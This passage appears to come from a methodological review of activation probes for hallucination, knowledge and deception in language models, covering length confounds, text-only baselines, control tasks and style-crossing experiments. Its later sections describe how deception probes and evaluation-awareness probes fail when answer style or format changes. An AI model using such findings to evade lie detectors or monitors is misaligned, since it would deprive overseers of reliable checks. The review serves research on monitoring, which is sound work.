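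So length contributes little to this probe's ranking. This is good evidence that averaged activations can carry information about content beyond length, but that information concerns whether a given text supports the response, not knowledge stored in the model. An observer can check the response against the documents it is given, but it has no such documents when the question is who won an Oscar.

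Separating the responses by task also lowers the probe's AUROC more than separating them by length does. RAGTruth, the dataset behind these figures, contains question answering, summaries, and descriptions of structured data, and the share of responses with unsupported claims ranges from 17.8 to 64.3 percent depending on the task. The probe's AUROC, averaged over the three tasks, is 0.859. How well length predicts unsupported claims also depends mostly on the task. Its AUROC is 0.712 for question answering, but 0.515 for summaries and 0.482 for descriptions of data, which is no better than guessing.

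Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, report a more extreme case of the same thing, without using activations. They asked six vision-language models about 856 chest X-rays and found that response length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of up to 0.908. Responses with errors averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without. But the study pools three kinds of question, and both length and error rate can vary widely between them. On yes/no questions, GPT-5.1's responses averaged 339 characters and its error rate was 29.8 percent. On requests for a differential diagnosis, the figures were 2,752 characters and 96.5 percent. A large part of the link between length and error could therefore come from the kind of question.

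Longer responses are also more likely to contain an error because they make more statements. If each statement independently has a 5 percent chance of being false, a response with one statement has a 5 percent chance of containing an error, and a response with ten has about a 40 percent chance. A study that labels whole responses by whether they contain any error will therefore find that length predicts error, even if the model is equally knowledgeable throughout.

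Length bands also have to be narrow enough. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) splits its results into four groups by length. Its detector, the Latent Critic, is a small set of added weights that runs alongside Qwen3-4B and alters its activations. The detector checks tool calls (structured commands a model sends to other software) for use of the wrong tool and for details the user never gave, such as an invented travel date.

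| Length of the tool call, in characters | Share with invented details or the wrong tool | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 89 | 0.447 | 0.966 |
| 90 to 127 | 0.608 | 0.965 |
| 128 to 173 | 0.584 | 0.980 |
| 174 to 853 | 0.697 | 0.955 |

Longer calls have one of these faults more often, but the detector works almost equally well in all four length groups. The last group covers a very wide range of lengths, so length could still help the detector within it. The AUROC was 0.865 for the longest tenth of the calls (292 characters or more), but with only 31 calls and a standard deviation of 0.08, it is hard to tell whether performance drops there.

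The Latent Critic was trained to reshape the activations, so its results don't show what the original activations contain. A linear probe on the original activations reached only 0.782 overall, and the researchers didn't split that figure by length. A similar-sized model that they trained to judge only the text also performed well in all four length groups, with AUROCs of 0.894 to 0.968. Good performance with length controlled therefore doesn't show that a detector needs activations. Testing that requires a comparison with text-only baselines.

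### Partial correlation

Bands waste data, especially when long answers are rare. Partial correlation uses all the answers at once by assuming that the relationships are linear. For a probe score $s$, correctness $y$ and length $L$, it is

$$r_{sy\cdot L}=\frac{r_{sy}-r_{sL}\,r_{yL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sL}^2)(1-r_{yL}^2)}},$$

where $r_{sy}$ is the ordinary correlation between score and correctness, and so on. It is the correlation that remains after one has subtracted from both $s$ and $y$ whatever a straight-line fit on length predicts.

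In the example with 200 answers, being short has a correlation of 0.6 with being known. If a probe's score has a correlation of 0.7 with being short, length alone would give the score a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, with being known. If the score's measured correlation with being known is 0.42, its partial correlation with length held fixed is zero. If the measured correlation is 0.60, the partial correlation is about 0.32, roughly half as large.

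One can also turn the question round and ask whether a score tracks length among answers that are equally correct. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, a workshop paper, did this for first-token confidence. Their score looks at the model's probabilities for the first meaningful token of the answer, such as "Rod". It is

$$\phi=1-\frac{H}{\log 100},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the 100 most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The score is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0 if it is spread evenly over the hundred. This is a reading of the model's output probabilities and not of its activations, but it comes from a point where the rest of the answer doesn't exist yet. It can only reflect the answer's length if the model's state already forecasts it.

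Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score had an average AUROC of 0.875 on 1,000 PopQA questions and 0.764 on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Its correlations with answer length were as follows.

| Dataset | Model | Correlation with length | After removing correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.14 | −0.04 |
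| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.05 |

On PopQA, the link between the score and length nearly vanishes among correct answers, so the score there is not simply a forecast of length. Confident answers are shorter mainly because they are more often correct, and correct answers are shorter. On TriviaQA, most of the link remains for Llama and Mistral, so their scores seem to have some connection with length that correctness doesn't explain.

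This test doesn't give the score's AUROC at a fixed length. I expect an adjustment for length to change the AUROC very little, because even the strongest raw correlation with length, −0.25, corresponds to only about 6 percent of the variance in the score. Eigenscore's correlation with length for Mistral is 0.89, which corresponds to about 80 percent of the variance, so an adjustment could change its AUROC greatly.

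### Regressing length out of the activations

The third method changes the probe's input. For each dimension $d$ of the activation vector, one fits a straight line to its relationship with length and keeps only the remainder:

$$\tilde h_d = h_d-(\hat\alpha_d+\hat\beta_d L).$$

Residualisation fits a line that predicts each activation dimension from length, then subtracts the prediction. One then trains a new probe on the remainders. The lines must be fitted on the training data only, because fitting them on the test examples would leak information about those examples into the probe.

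*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), a single-author preprint, applied this method to a probe that predicts whether code will pass its tests. The probe used activations from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 444 programming problems, taken as 2,560 numbers at the last prompt token, before the model writes anything. Over 50 random splits, the average AUROC was 0.881 with the original activations and 0.842 after removing prompt length. Prompt length alone gave 0.657.

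The adjustment is for the length of the prompt, not the response. Activations at the last prompt token can reflect the response's length only as a forecast. Such a forecast might be useful here because the model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so a problem that needed a longer solution would fail regardless of the model's skill. Prompt length is probably a proxy for difficulty, since harder problems tend to need longer descriptions. Adjusting for it removes only the part of difficulty that goes with long descriptions, so the result doesn't separate whether a problem is hard from whether this model can solve it.

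The drop from 0.881 to 0.842 may also overstate what prompt length contributed. In the example with 200 answers, an activation dimension might be 1 for known answers and 0 for unknown ones at every length, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its AUROC would be 0.92. Because most short answers are known, the dimension would average 0.8 for short answers and 0.2 for long ones, and the regression would subtract those averages. This would shrink the gap between a short known answer and a long unknown one from 1 to 0.4 without reducing the noise. The AUROC would fall to 0.79, even though the dimension is related to length only because known answers tend to be short. Comparing answers within length bands would keep the AUROC at 0.92, because the gap between known and unknown answers of the same length would still be 1.

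The opposite failure happens when the effect of length isn't linear. Suppose answers are 10, 60 or 110 tokens long, equally often, and some dimension is 1 for the short and long ones and 0 for the middle ones. The best straight line is flat, so the regression removes nothing. If the shortest answers are mostly refusals and the longest are mostly rambling, that dimension still predicts errors very well after the regression. Partial correlation fails in the same way. Narrow length bands avoid the problem, and fitting a flexible curve instead of a line would also help.

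Di Cicco tried three nonlinear models for predicting success from prompt length, but used only a linear method to remove the effect of prompt length. None of the three models beat the simple baseline's 0.657. A probe that detected only prompt length could hardly beat the best predictor based on prompt length, so the probe's unadjusted 0.881 rules out prompt length as the whole explanation, even if the removal was imperfect. The adjustment estimates how much of the probe's performance prompt length explains, and that estimate is less secure.

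A nonlinear probe could recover more about length, because the norm of an averaged vector can still depend on length after all linear trends are removed.

### When not knowing makes the answer longer

All three methods treat length as a nuisance, so when length is a mediator they remove real evidence of missing knowledge.

In the example with 200 answers, suppose that the lengths differ only because of ignorance. Length alone, which scores 0.80, then detects missing knowledge indirectly, but its AUROC of 0.50 within bands makes it look worthless. Comparing answers within bands is better suited to testing whether the activations represent knowledge apart from how the answer is written, though it is imperfect too.

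The bands compare unusual cases. Most known answers in the example are short, and the 20 long ones may be long because the model was less sure of those facts and qualified them. If so, the long band compares unknown answers with half-known ones, and a probe that measures knowledge accurately will do worse there than on typical answers. The probe's performance could then drop after adjustment because the comparison is harder, even if the probe doesn't rely on length.

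Adjusting for length can also create a signal where there was none. Suppose again that there are 100 known and 100 unknown answers, and that the prompts for half of each group included the instruction "Explain your answer in detail". An answer is long if its prompt included the instruction or the model didn't know the answer, and short otherwise. The instruction is unrelated to whether the model knows the answer, so a probe that detects only the instruction has an AUROC of 0.50 overall.

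Comparing answers of the same length leaves only the long ones, because the short answers are all known and provide no pairs. The long answers include 50 known answers, all with the instruction, and 100 unknown answers, half of them with it. A long answer without the instruction must be unknown, because nothing else would have made it long. The probe that detects the instruction now ranks half of the pairs correctly and ties on the other half, so its AUROC is 0.75. A researcher who checked only this adjusted figure would conclude that the probe had found knowledge independent of length.

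A causal diagram helps by showing which variables affect length. Here the instruction does, so it should be held fixed along with length, and comparing only long answers that had the instruction brings the probe back to 0.50. In real data, the other causes of length are often unrecorded. They may include the topic, the number of names a correct answer needs, or chance variation in how the model starts its first sentence. Cutting every answer at the same token, or collecting cases that go against the usual relation between length and correctness, avoids some of the statistical modelling, but both methods still select among answers whose length was determined by the model. Breaking the link between knowledge and length requires setting length independently of the model's knowledge, for instance by assigning the instruction to explain at random and comparing answers across the two instructions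 without sorting them by the resulting length.

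## Baselines that see only the answer or only the text

Correcting for length accounts for only one surface feature of an answer. Withholding the question tests for all such features at once. A model that reads only "Rod Steiger." can't determine whether the answer is correct, because that depends on the question. If a probe on activations recorded this way still separates correct answers from wrong ones, some feature of the answers predicts the label. In that case, the probe's success with the question included doesn't show that it relates the answer to the question.

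To withhold the question, a researcher has to remove it from the model's input, not just discard the activations at its tokens. Rathmayr and colleagues discard the activations at the document and question tokens, because supported and unsupported responses to the same passage share them. But the passage is still in their observer model's input, and attention can carry its content into the activations of the response.

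A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives only words. It tests whether the activations provide any information that the text doesn't.

### Removing the question and the documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model receives documents with a question and should base its answer on them. Magata and Shimomura (2026), in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested probes for this setting with and without the input. They ran finished answers through a model in three ways: alone, after the question, and after the question and documents. The probes used measures of how the hidden states change and of how the model's next-token predictions develop across layers.

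On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe for hallucinated answers reached an AUPRC of 0.97 with the full input, and the answer alone accounted for 80.6 percent of the signal above baseline. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the probe flags.

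In the table of four answers about the 1968 Oscar, the probe finds the hedged wrong answer most suspect, then the long correct one, then "Paul Newman", then "Rod Steiger". Precision is 1 when the probe reaches the first wrong answer and 2/3 when it reaches the second, which averages 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset, but its AUPRC is about equal to the share of hallucinated answers, $\pi$. If that is the baseline that Magata and Shimomura used, the share due to the answer is

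$$\frac{\mathrm{AUPRC}_{\text{answer only}}-\pi}{\mathrm{AUPRC}_{\text{full input}}-\pi}.$$

80.6 percent corresponds to an answer-only AUPRC of about 0.88 if half of the answers are hallucinated, and about 0.82 if one in five are.

How well a probe does from the answer alone depends on where the wrong answers come from. In a stress test, Gemini-2.5-flash wrote convincing wrong answers to go with existing correct ones, and the answer alone did nearly as well as the full input. If one source writes all the wrong answers and another writes all the correct ones, a probe only has to tell the two sources apart. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote both the correct and the wrong answers, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question gave a modest but consistent gain.

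Magata and Shimomura also shuffled the labels and, separately, replaced the answers with hashes (meaningless strings computed from the text). They conclude from these controls that the answer-only signal comes from the natural wording of the answers and not from a simple leak in the experiment. The controls can't show whether the probe picks up style or content, because hashing destroys both.

### What an answer can reveal without its question

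An answer that restates the question can be true or false by itself. The long correct answer from the first section gives Rod Steiger as the winner of the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, and a model that has learned this fact can recognize the answer as true without seeing the question. A probe that succeeds on such answers alone may still be reading factual knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked only on standalone statements, so withholding a question could not have exposed a flaw in it.

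Short answers make a cleaner test, since "Rod Steiger." is neither true nor false without the question. Another option is to include true statements that don't answer the question, such as that Steiger played a police chief. A probe that checks only whether the text is true would classify them as correct.

It is harder to judge from the answer alone whether documents support it, because the same sentence can be faithful to one document and not to another. But if the documents were public, a model might identify a company's true revenue from its training data. The 80.6 percent on PHANTOM could therefore reflect both writing style and some knowledge of the facts, neither of which involves checking the answer against the documents.

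A high answer-only score also doesn't show that a probe given the full input uses only the answer. The documents alone might be enough for a high score too. The answer and the documents would then contain overlapping evidence, and the 80.6 percent wouldn't measure how much the probe relies on each.

Research on natural language inference had the same problem earlier. The task is to decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone beat guessing, although the task makes no sense without a premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that such a classifier got right and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input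 still used the context, even when the hypothesis strongly suggested the original label. The 2023 paper repeated the test on more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on full inputs sometimes rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and data.

The same edit would work for probes. We could keep the answer, change the document so that it no longer supports the answer, and see whether the probe's score changes. A linear probe may be more prone to the shortcut than these models were, because the models could learn during training to relate the two texts, while a probe is trained on fixed activations.

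A low answer-only score doesn't rule out surface features either, because some of them depend on both the question and the answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' Volvo example, the correct candidates repeated a word from the question and the wrong ones didn't. An answer-only probe can't detect that overlap, but a probe can use it when the model has also read the question.

### When the prompt contains both answers

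A benchmark can also leak the label through the prompt. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a preprint, compares 22 detection methods on six datasets and reports that four of the datasets present a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt. It calls this setup "teacher-forced", but the term usually means running a finished answer through a model, with or without showing it the alternative.

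Their text control, TxtEmb, measures how many words the hallucinated answer shares with the reference, giving more weight to rare words. The table gives AUROCs for the control and three of the methods with Llama-3.3-70B. In the first four datasets the prompts contain both answers, and in the last two a model wrote the answers freely.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
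|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.77 | |
| CAA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.44 | | |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

CAA scores an answer by how well its activations line up with the average activation difference between correct and hallucinated answers. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's method, is here a linear probe on the last token's activations at one layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT averages activations over the response at each of four upper layers and applies a linear probe to the differences between those layers.

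Hussain and Kantarcioglu summarize the pattern as scores of 0.85 to 1.00 that fall to near chance once the artefact is removed. The most direct evidence is a rerun of DRIFT on HaluEval with freely written responses, in which its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The leak may not explain the whole drop, because the rerun also changed the source of the answers. ChatGPT wrote the answer pairs in HaluEval, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than mistakes written on request. Most methods did not have high scores to begin with. SAPLMA got only 0.54 on HaluEval even with both answers in the prompt.

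TxtEmb isn't a fair proxy for surface features because it uses the reference answer, which a probe reading a single answer doesn't have. Comparing words with the reference is enough to spot most wrong answers. A score of 0.98 shows that the label is easy to predict from the two texts together, which matters when the prompt contains both, but it doesn't show how well the label can be predicted from the wording of one answer.

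The two supervised probes still performed well on HaluBench, with an average AUROC of about 0.88 over twelve models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. However, HaluBench may contain surface cues, since TxtEmb scores 0.77 on it in the results tables, although a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50. In a separate analysis, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench and 0.640 on HaluEval itself, so the two datasets seem to share some cue, whether factual or stylistic.

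The near-chance results on RAGTruth conflict with Rathmayr and colleagues' AUROC of 0.894 on the same dataset, also from a linear probe on averaged response activations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth responses, 400 of them for training. An AUROC from the remaining 100 has a standard error of about 0.06, too small to explain the gap, so the difference probably comes from the training set or the setup. The preprint is also inconsistent in other places. DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in one table and 0.89 in another, and one method reaches 0.78 on RAGTruth although the text gives 0.57 as the maximum. The drop on HaluEval is large enough to take seriously, but I wouldn't rely on the other figures without a replication.

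### What activations add to the words of the question

Kazei compares activations with text directly. The probes use activations at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, so the matching baselines receive the question but not the answer. The four baselines are logistic regressions. One uses the words of the question, and another uses numeric features of the text. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth adds both the subject area and a label for how hard the question should be. Each probe has to beat the strongest of the four.

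With Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved the prediction of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points, within the variation between test folds (3 to 6 points). On the obscure older questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best baseline. Picking the best of 29 layers also favours the probe slightly. For this model and question set, nearly all of the probe's accuracy could come from information plainly available in the question.

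Predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer went better. The activations added 7.4 points, about four times the variation between folds. But the probe seems to detect the words the model is about to write, since nearly all of Qwen's refusals start with "As of my knowledge cutoff" and the ten tokens that the probe's direction promotes most are all versions of "as".

Kazei tested this by adding the refusal direction to the activations at the last prompt token. When the added vector was 0.9 times the size of the activations, 29 of 30 previously wrong answers opened like refusals, but only 9 ended up as refusals. Subtracting the direction where the model had refused mostly produced wrong answers. So the 7.4 points come from information that the baselines couldn't extract from the question, but that information concerns how the response will open, not whether the model has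 the fact.

Other models gave different results. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the activations added. The refusal column uses Kazei's own questions, and the other two columns give results for predicting correctness on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Refusal or wrong answer | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 24.9 | 21.3 |

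Llama refuses far more often than Qwen on PopQA, and a refusal counts as incorrect, so Llama's probe might only be predicting refusals. But with refusals removed, the margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. Model size doesn't seem to explain the margins either, because Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. When Kazei applied a probe trained on one of Llama's three question sets to another set, the probe kept 81 percent of its margin over always guessing the more common label, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the vocabulary of particular questions.

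The Llama result is good evidence that activations can contain more about correctness than simple text features do, but weaker evidence that they contain more than any text classifier could find. Kazei acknowledges that the baselines probably underestimate what a general text classifier would extract. For instance, a classifier that had information about which films and actors are famous could predict much better which questions a small model gets right. Li, Ma and Wang similarly object that comparisons with output signals often use simple baselines, and when they used a stronger one, hidden states added little.

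### Giving the text to another language model

The most demanding text baseline is a language model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used one to test verbalization, in which one model describes another model's activations in words. The verbalization method Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into the describing model while it processes a prompt. Another, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains the describing model to answer questions about all the tokens' activations.

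The test questions asked for simple facts about whatever the original text mentioned, such as the currency of a country. The baseline was the same model given the text and the question, with no activations. The accuracies below are averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

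The activations gave no advantage on average, so high accuracy on these questions doesn't show that a description reveals anything about the model under study. The describing model might be recovering the original text from the activations and answering from its own memory. To test whether this was possible, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations. An ordinary Llama model given the reconstruction averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for LIT on the same layer.

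They then removed the overlap in knowledge by training the model under study on facts about invented people with invented attributes. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. After the describing model had also learned about such people, LIT averaged 0.24. It averaged 0.27 when the activations came from a model that had never learned about them, so the describing model was evidently producing answers of its own. Lucky guesses probably account for part of both scores, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. A linear probe averaged only 0.25 in the first of these settings, so the activations may also have held little easily readable information about the invented people.

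Detectors that pass a response to a second language model can use facts that model learned from web text. If it learned who won the Oscar, it can classify "Paul Newman" as wrong whether or not the model that wrote the answer had learned the fact. A linear probe has no such training, so this problem doesn't apply to it directly.

### Control tasks

A linear probe can still memorize its training data, and control tasks measure how much that could explain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs. "Actor" might always count as a verb and "award" as a preposition. No language model has a reason to encode these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. They define

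$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an older language model, tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing words.

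*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its method, which obtains the tags by prompting the model, scored 74.5 percent on a similar control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper suggests this is because the activations themselves can help with random tags, for instance by making each word easy to identify.

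Random tags do not control for length, as the first section explained, but shuffling the real labels only among answers of equal length does. In the example with 200 answers, 80 of the 100 short answers and 20 of the 100 long ones would still count as known after shuffling. A probe that detects only length would have an AUROC of 0.80 with both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero. The probe with an overall AUROC of 0.86 would have a selectivity of 0.06.

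*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design to control for position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning helps the model when inserted into another run. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

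### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score, as Kazei does, can make useful activations look worthless. Suppose that in the example with 200 answers, an activation dimension is 1 for the 20 long answers that are known and 0 for everything else. Length alone classifies 160 answers correctly, or 80 percent. The dimension alone classifies 120 correctly, or 60 percent, if every answer with a 0 is treated as unknown. The subtraction gives −20 points, although the dimension identifies exactly the long answers that length misclassifies. A probe given both length and the dimension classifies all 100 long answers and 80 of the short ones correctly, or 90 percent, which is 10 points more than length alone.

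Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose measuring this gain. One probe receives the baseline features $B$ together with the activations $h$, and a second receives $B$ with zeros in place of the activations:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0]).$$

If performance is the negative of the average log loss, the result estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,h),$$

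where $Y$ is the label and $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in a chosen family $\mathcal V$, such as linear classifiers, can achieve.

A comparison of the two methods on ELMo used the same baseline for both, a vector for each word that ignores its context. Subtracting the baseline's score left 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Giving the baseline to the probe as an input left 0.22 and 0.20. The drop between layers was therefore 0.04 bits by the first method and 0.02 by the second, so about half of the apparent loss was in information available from the word alone.

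The restriction to a family of predictors matters because a model computes its activations from the text. Ordinary information theory puts no limit on computation, and by that standard the activations can't contain anything about the label that the full input text lacks. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption, where a document and its encrypted copy contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the original. Activations add information in a form that a simple classifier can use, and how much they add depends on the classifier used on the text.

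A weak text baseline therefore makes activations appear to hold information that the text lacks. If $B$ contains only the number of words and the classifier is linear, an activation dimension that is nonlinearly related to length will appear to add information, just as a linear correction for length does not fully remove that relationship.

A strong baseline can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the text classifier is a large language model that can recall who won a film award in 1968, and it matches the probe exactly. The activations then add nothing for someone who could run that classifier instead. But the tie isn't evidence that the probe relies on style, because the classifier may have judged the answers by recalling the winner. Testing for style requires a classifier that can learn wording and format from the training answers but has no stored facts about film awards.

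## Experiments that change the style and keep the content

Length corrections and text baselines show which surface features could account for a probe's success. Researchers can test whether those features do account for it by setting the style of each answer themselves, so that style no longer correlates with what the model knows.

### Crossing knowledge with style

Suppose a model has learned who won Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony but not who won in 1969. For 1969 it guesses Peter O'Toole, but the winner was Cliff Robertson. Writing each answer both plainly and with a hedge gives four texts. The table shows made-up scores for these texts from three probes: one that detects only whether the model has learned the fact, one that detects only hedging, and one that responds to both.

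| Content and style | Answer | Knowledge probe | Style probe | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, plain | Rod Steiger won. | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Known, hedged | I am not certain, but I think Rod Steiger won. | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unknown, plain | Peter O'Toole won. | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Unknown, hedged | I am not certain, but I think Peter O'Toole won. | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A model that hedges when it lacks the fact will mostly write answers like those in the top and bottom rows. All three probes score the top row 0.8 and the bottom row 0.2, so ordinary data isn't enough to tell the probes apart. Their scores differ on the middle rows, where the knowledge probe still scores the known answer higher while the style probe scores the unknown one higher.

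With $s$ for the score and subscripts for known or unknown ($K$, $U$) and plain or hedged ($P$, $H$), the average effects are

$$\text{knowledge}=\frac{(s_{KP}+s_{KH})-(s_{UP}+s_{UH})}{2},\qquad \text{style}=\frac{(s_{KP}+s_{UP})-(s_{KH}+s_{UH})}{2}.$$

For the mixture, these are 0.4 and 0.2. AUROC would not reveal the style effect, because it is 1.0 over all four answers for both the mixture and the knowledge probe. But with a threshold of 0.7 tuned on plain answers, the mixture would wrongly reject the hedged answer about Steiger.

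*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses this layout for prompts. Some probes seem to detect whether a model is being tested or used for real, but tests tend to have a rigid format, such as multiple choice. The study therefore includes evaluation and deployment prompts in both benchmark and casual formats. Ordinary data lack deployment prompts in benchmark format, so the researchers had a language model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions. The casual evaluation prompts come from a separate dialogue dataset, so content probably varies along with format among the evaluation prompts.

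### Deception probes in eight styles

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested combinations of style and honesty, rather than of style and knowledge. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 factual questions twice. One system prompt (instructions that come before the user's question) asked for an honest answer and the other for a deliberately false one. A linear probe on the last response token separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

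Kumar then added a style, such as pirate, Shakespearean or formal academic, to both system prompts. For each of eight styles, the models wrote 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers, and Kumar applied the original probe to them without retraining it.

| Model | Neutral style | Mean of eight styles | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) | 0.820 (formal academic) |
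| 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) | 0.865 (Shakespearean) |
| 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) | 0.672 (pirate) |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) | 0.544 (pirate) |

Kumar proposes that the probe had learned small stylistic differences between the neutral honest and deceptive answers, and that the new style overwrites them, more thoroughly in larger models because they follow style instructions better. This fits the decline from 4B to 27B, but if it were the full explanation, the 1B probe should hold up best, and it doesn't.

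Kumar tested whether varied training data would help by adding pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training set and holding out the other four styles.

| Test answers | 4B, neutral training | 4B, varied training | 27B, neutral training | 27B, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four styles used in varied training | 0.905 | 0.997 | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Four held-out styles | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |
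| Sarcastic (one of the held-out styles) | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |

Most of the recovery at 27B seems to come from the choice of layer, although Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse was an artefact of narrow training data. Kumar had selected a new layer for this experiment, 34 instead of 27. The 27B probe with varied training works very well on styles it never saw, but the probe with neutral training already averages 0.921 on the same styles, compared with 0.485 over all eight styles in the earlier test. Varied training therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.06. The 4B scores also changed between the two experiments, for instance from 0.542 to 0.993 on robotic answers with neutral training. Results this unstable are weak evidence of how robustness depends on model size.

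Kumar also compared the original probes with a text-only baseline, a logistic regression on word frequencies. The probe's advantage in AUROC grew from 0.442 at 1B to 0.522 at 27B, which Kumar interprets as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways less visible in the text. But since the 27B probe scored 1.000, the baseline must have scored 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. Kumar warns that baselines below 0.5 mechanically inflate the advantage at 12B and 27B. Measured against guessing, the advantage could be at most 0.5. The baseline is also weak because word frequencies leave out word order, and standard software rescales them in a way that hides most differences in length.

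A more serious problem is that the probe seems to detect the instruction to lie, which stays in the model's input whatever the style. According to a simple text match, 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" answers still contained the correct answer. The probe distinguished these failed lies from honest answers as well as it did successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 at 27B. Kumar acknowledges that the probe with varied training may just be better at recognizing the instruction. So the fact that a probe still works after a change of style is not evidence that it detects whether the answer is false.

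### True and false answers under the same persona

Putting true and false answers after the same prompt rules out the instruction as an explanation. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this with 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a British wizard. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered about 1,500 yes/no questions in a short sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona. The researchers kept only questions on which the assistant was right and the persona wrong, so the models had the required knowledge in every case.

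They then tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception, an adapted version of one of them, and a new probe. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In later tests, they used teacher forcing to place both answers after the same prompt, either the persona prompt or the assistant prompt. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama. The last column comes from a separate test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction.

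| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after persona prompt | Both after assistant prompt | Correct answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" after an honest or deceptive answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.032 |
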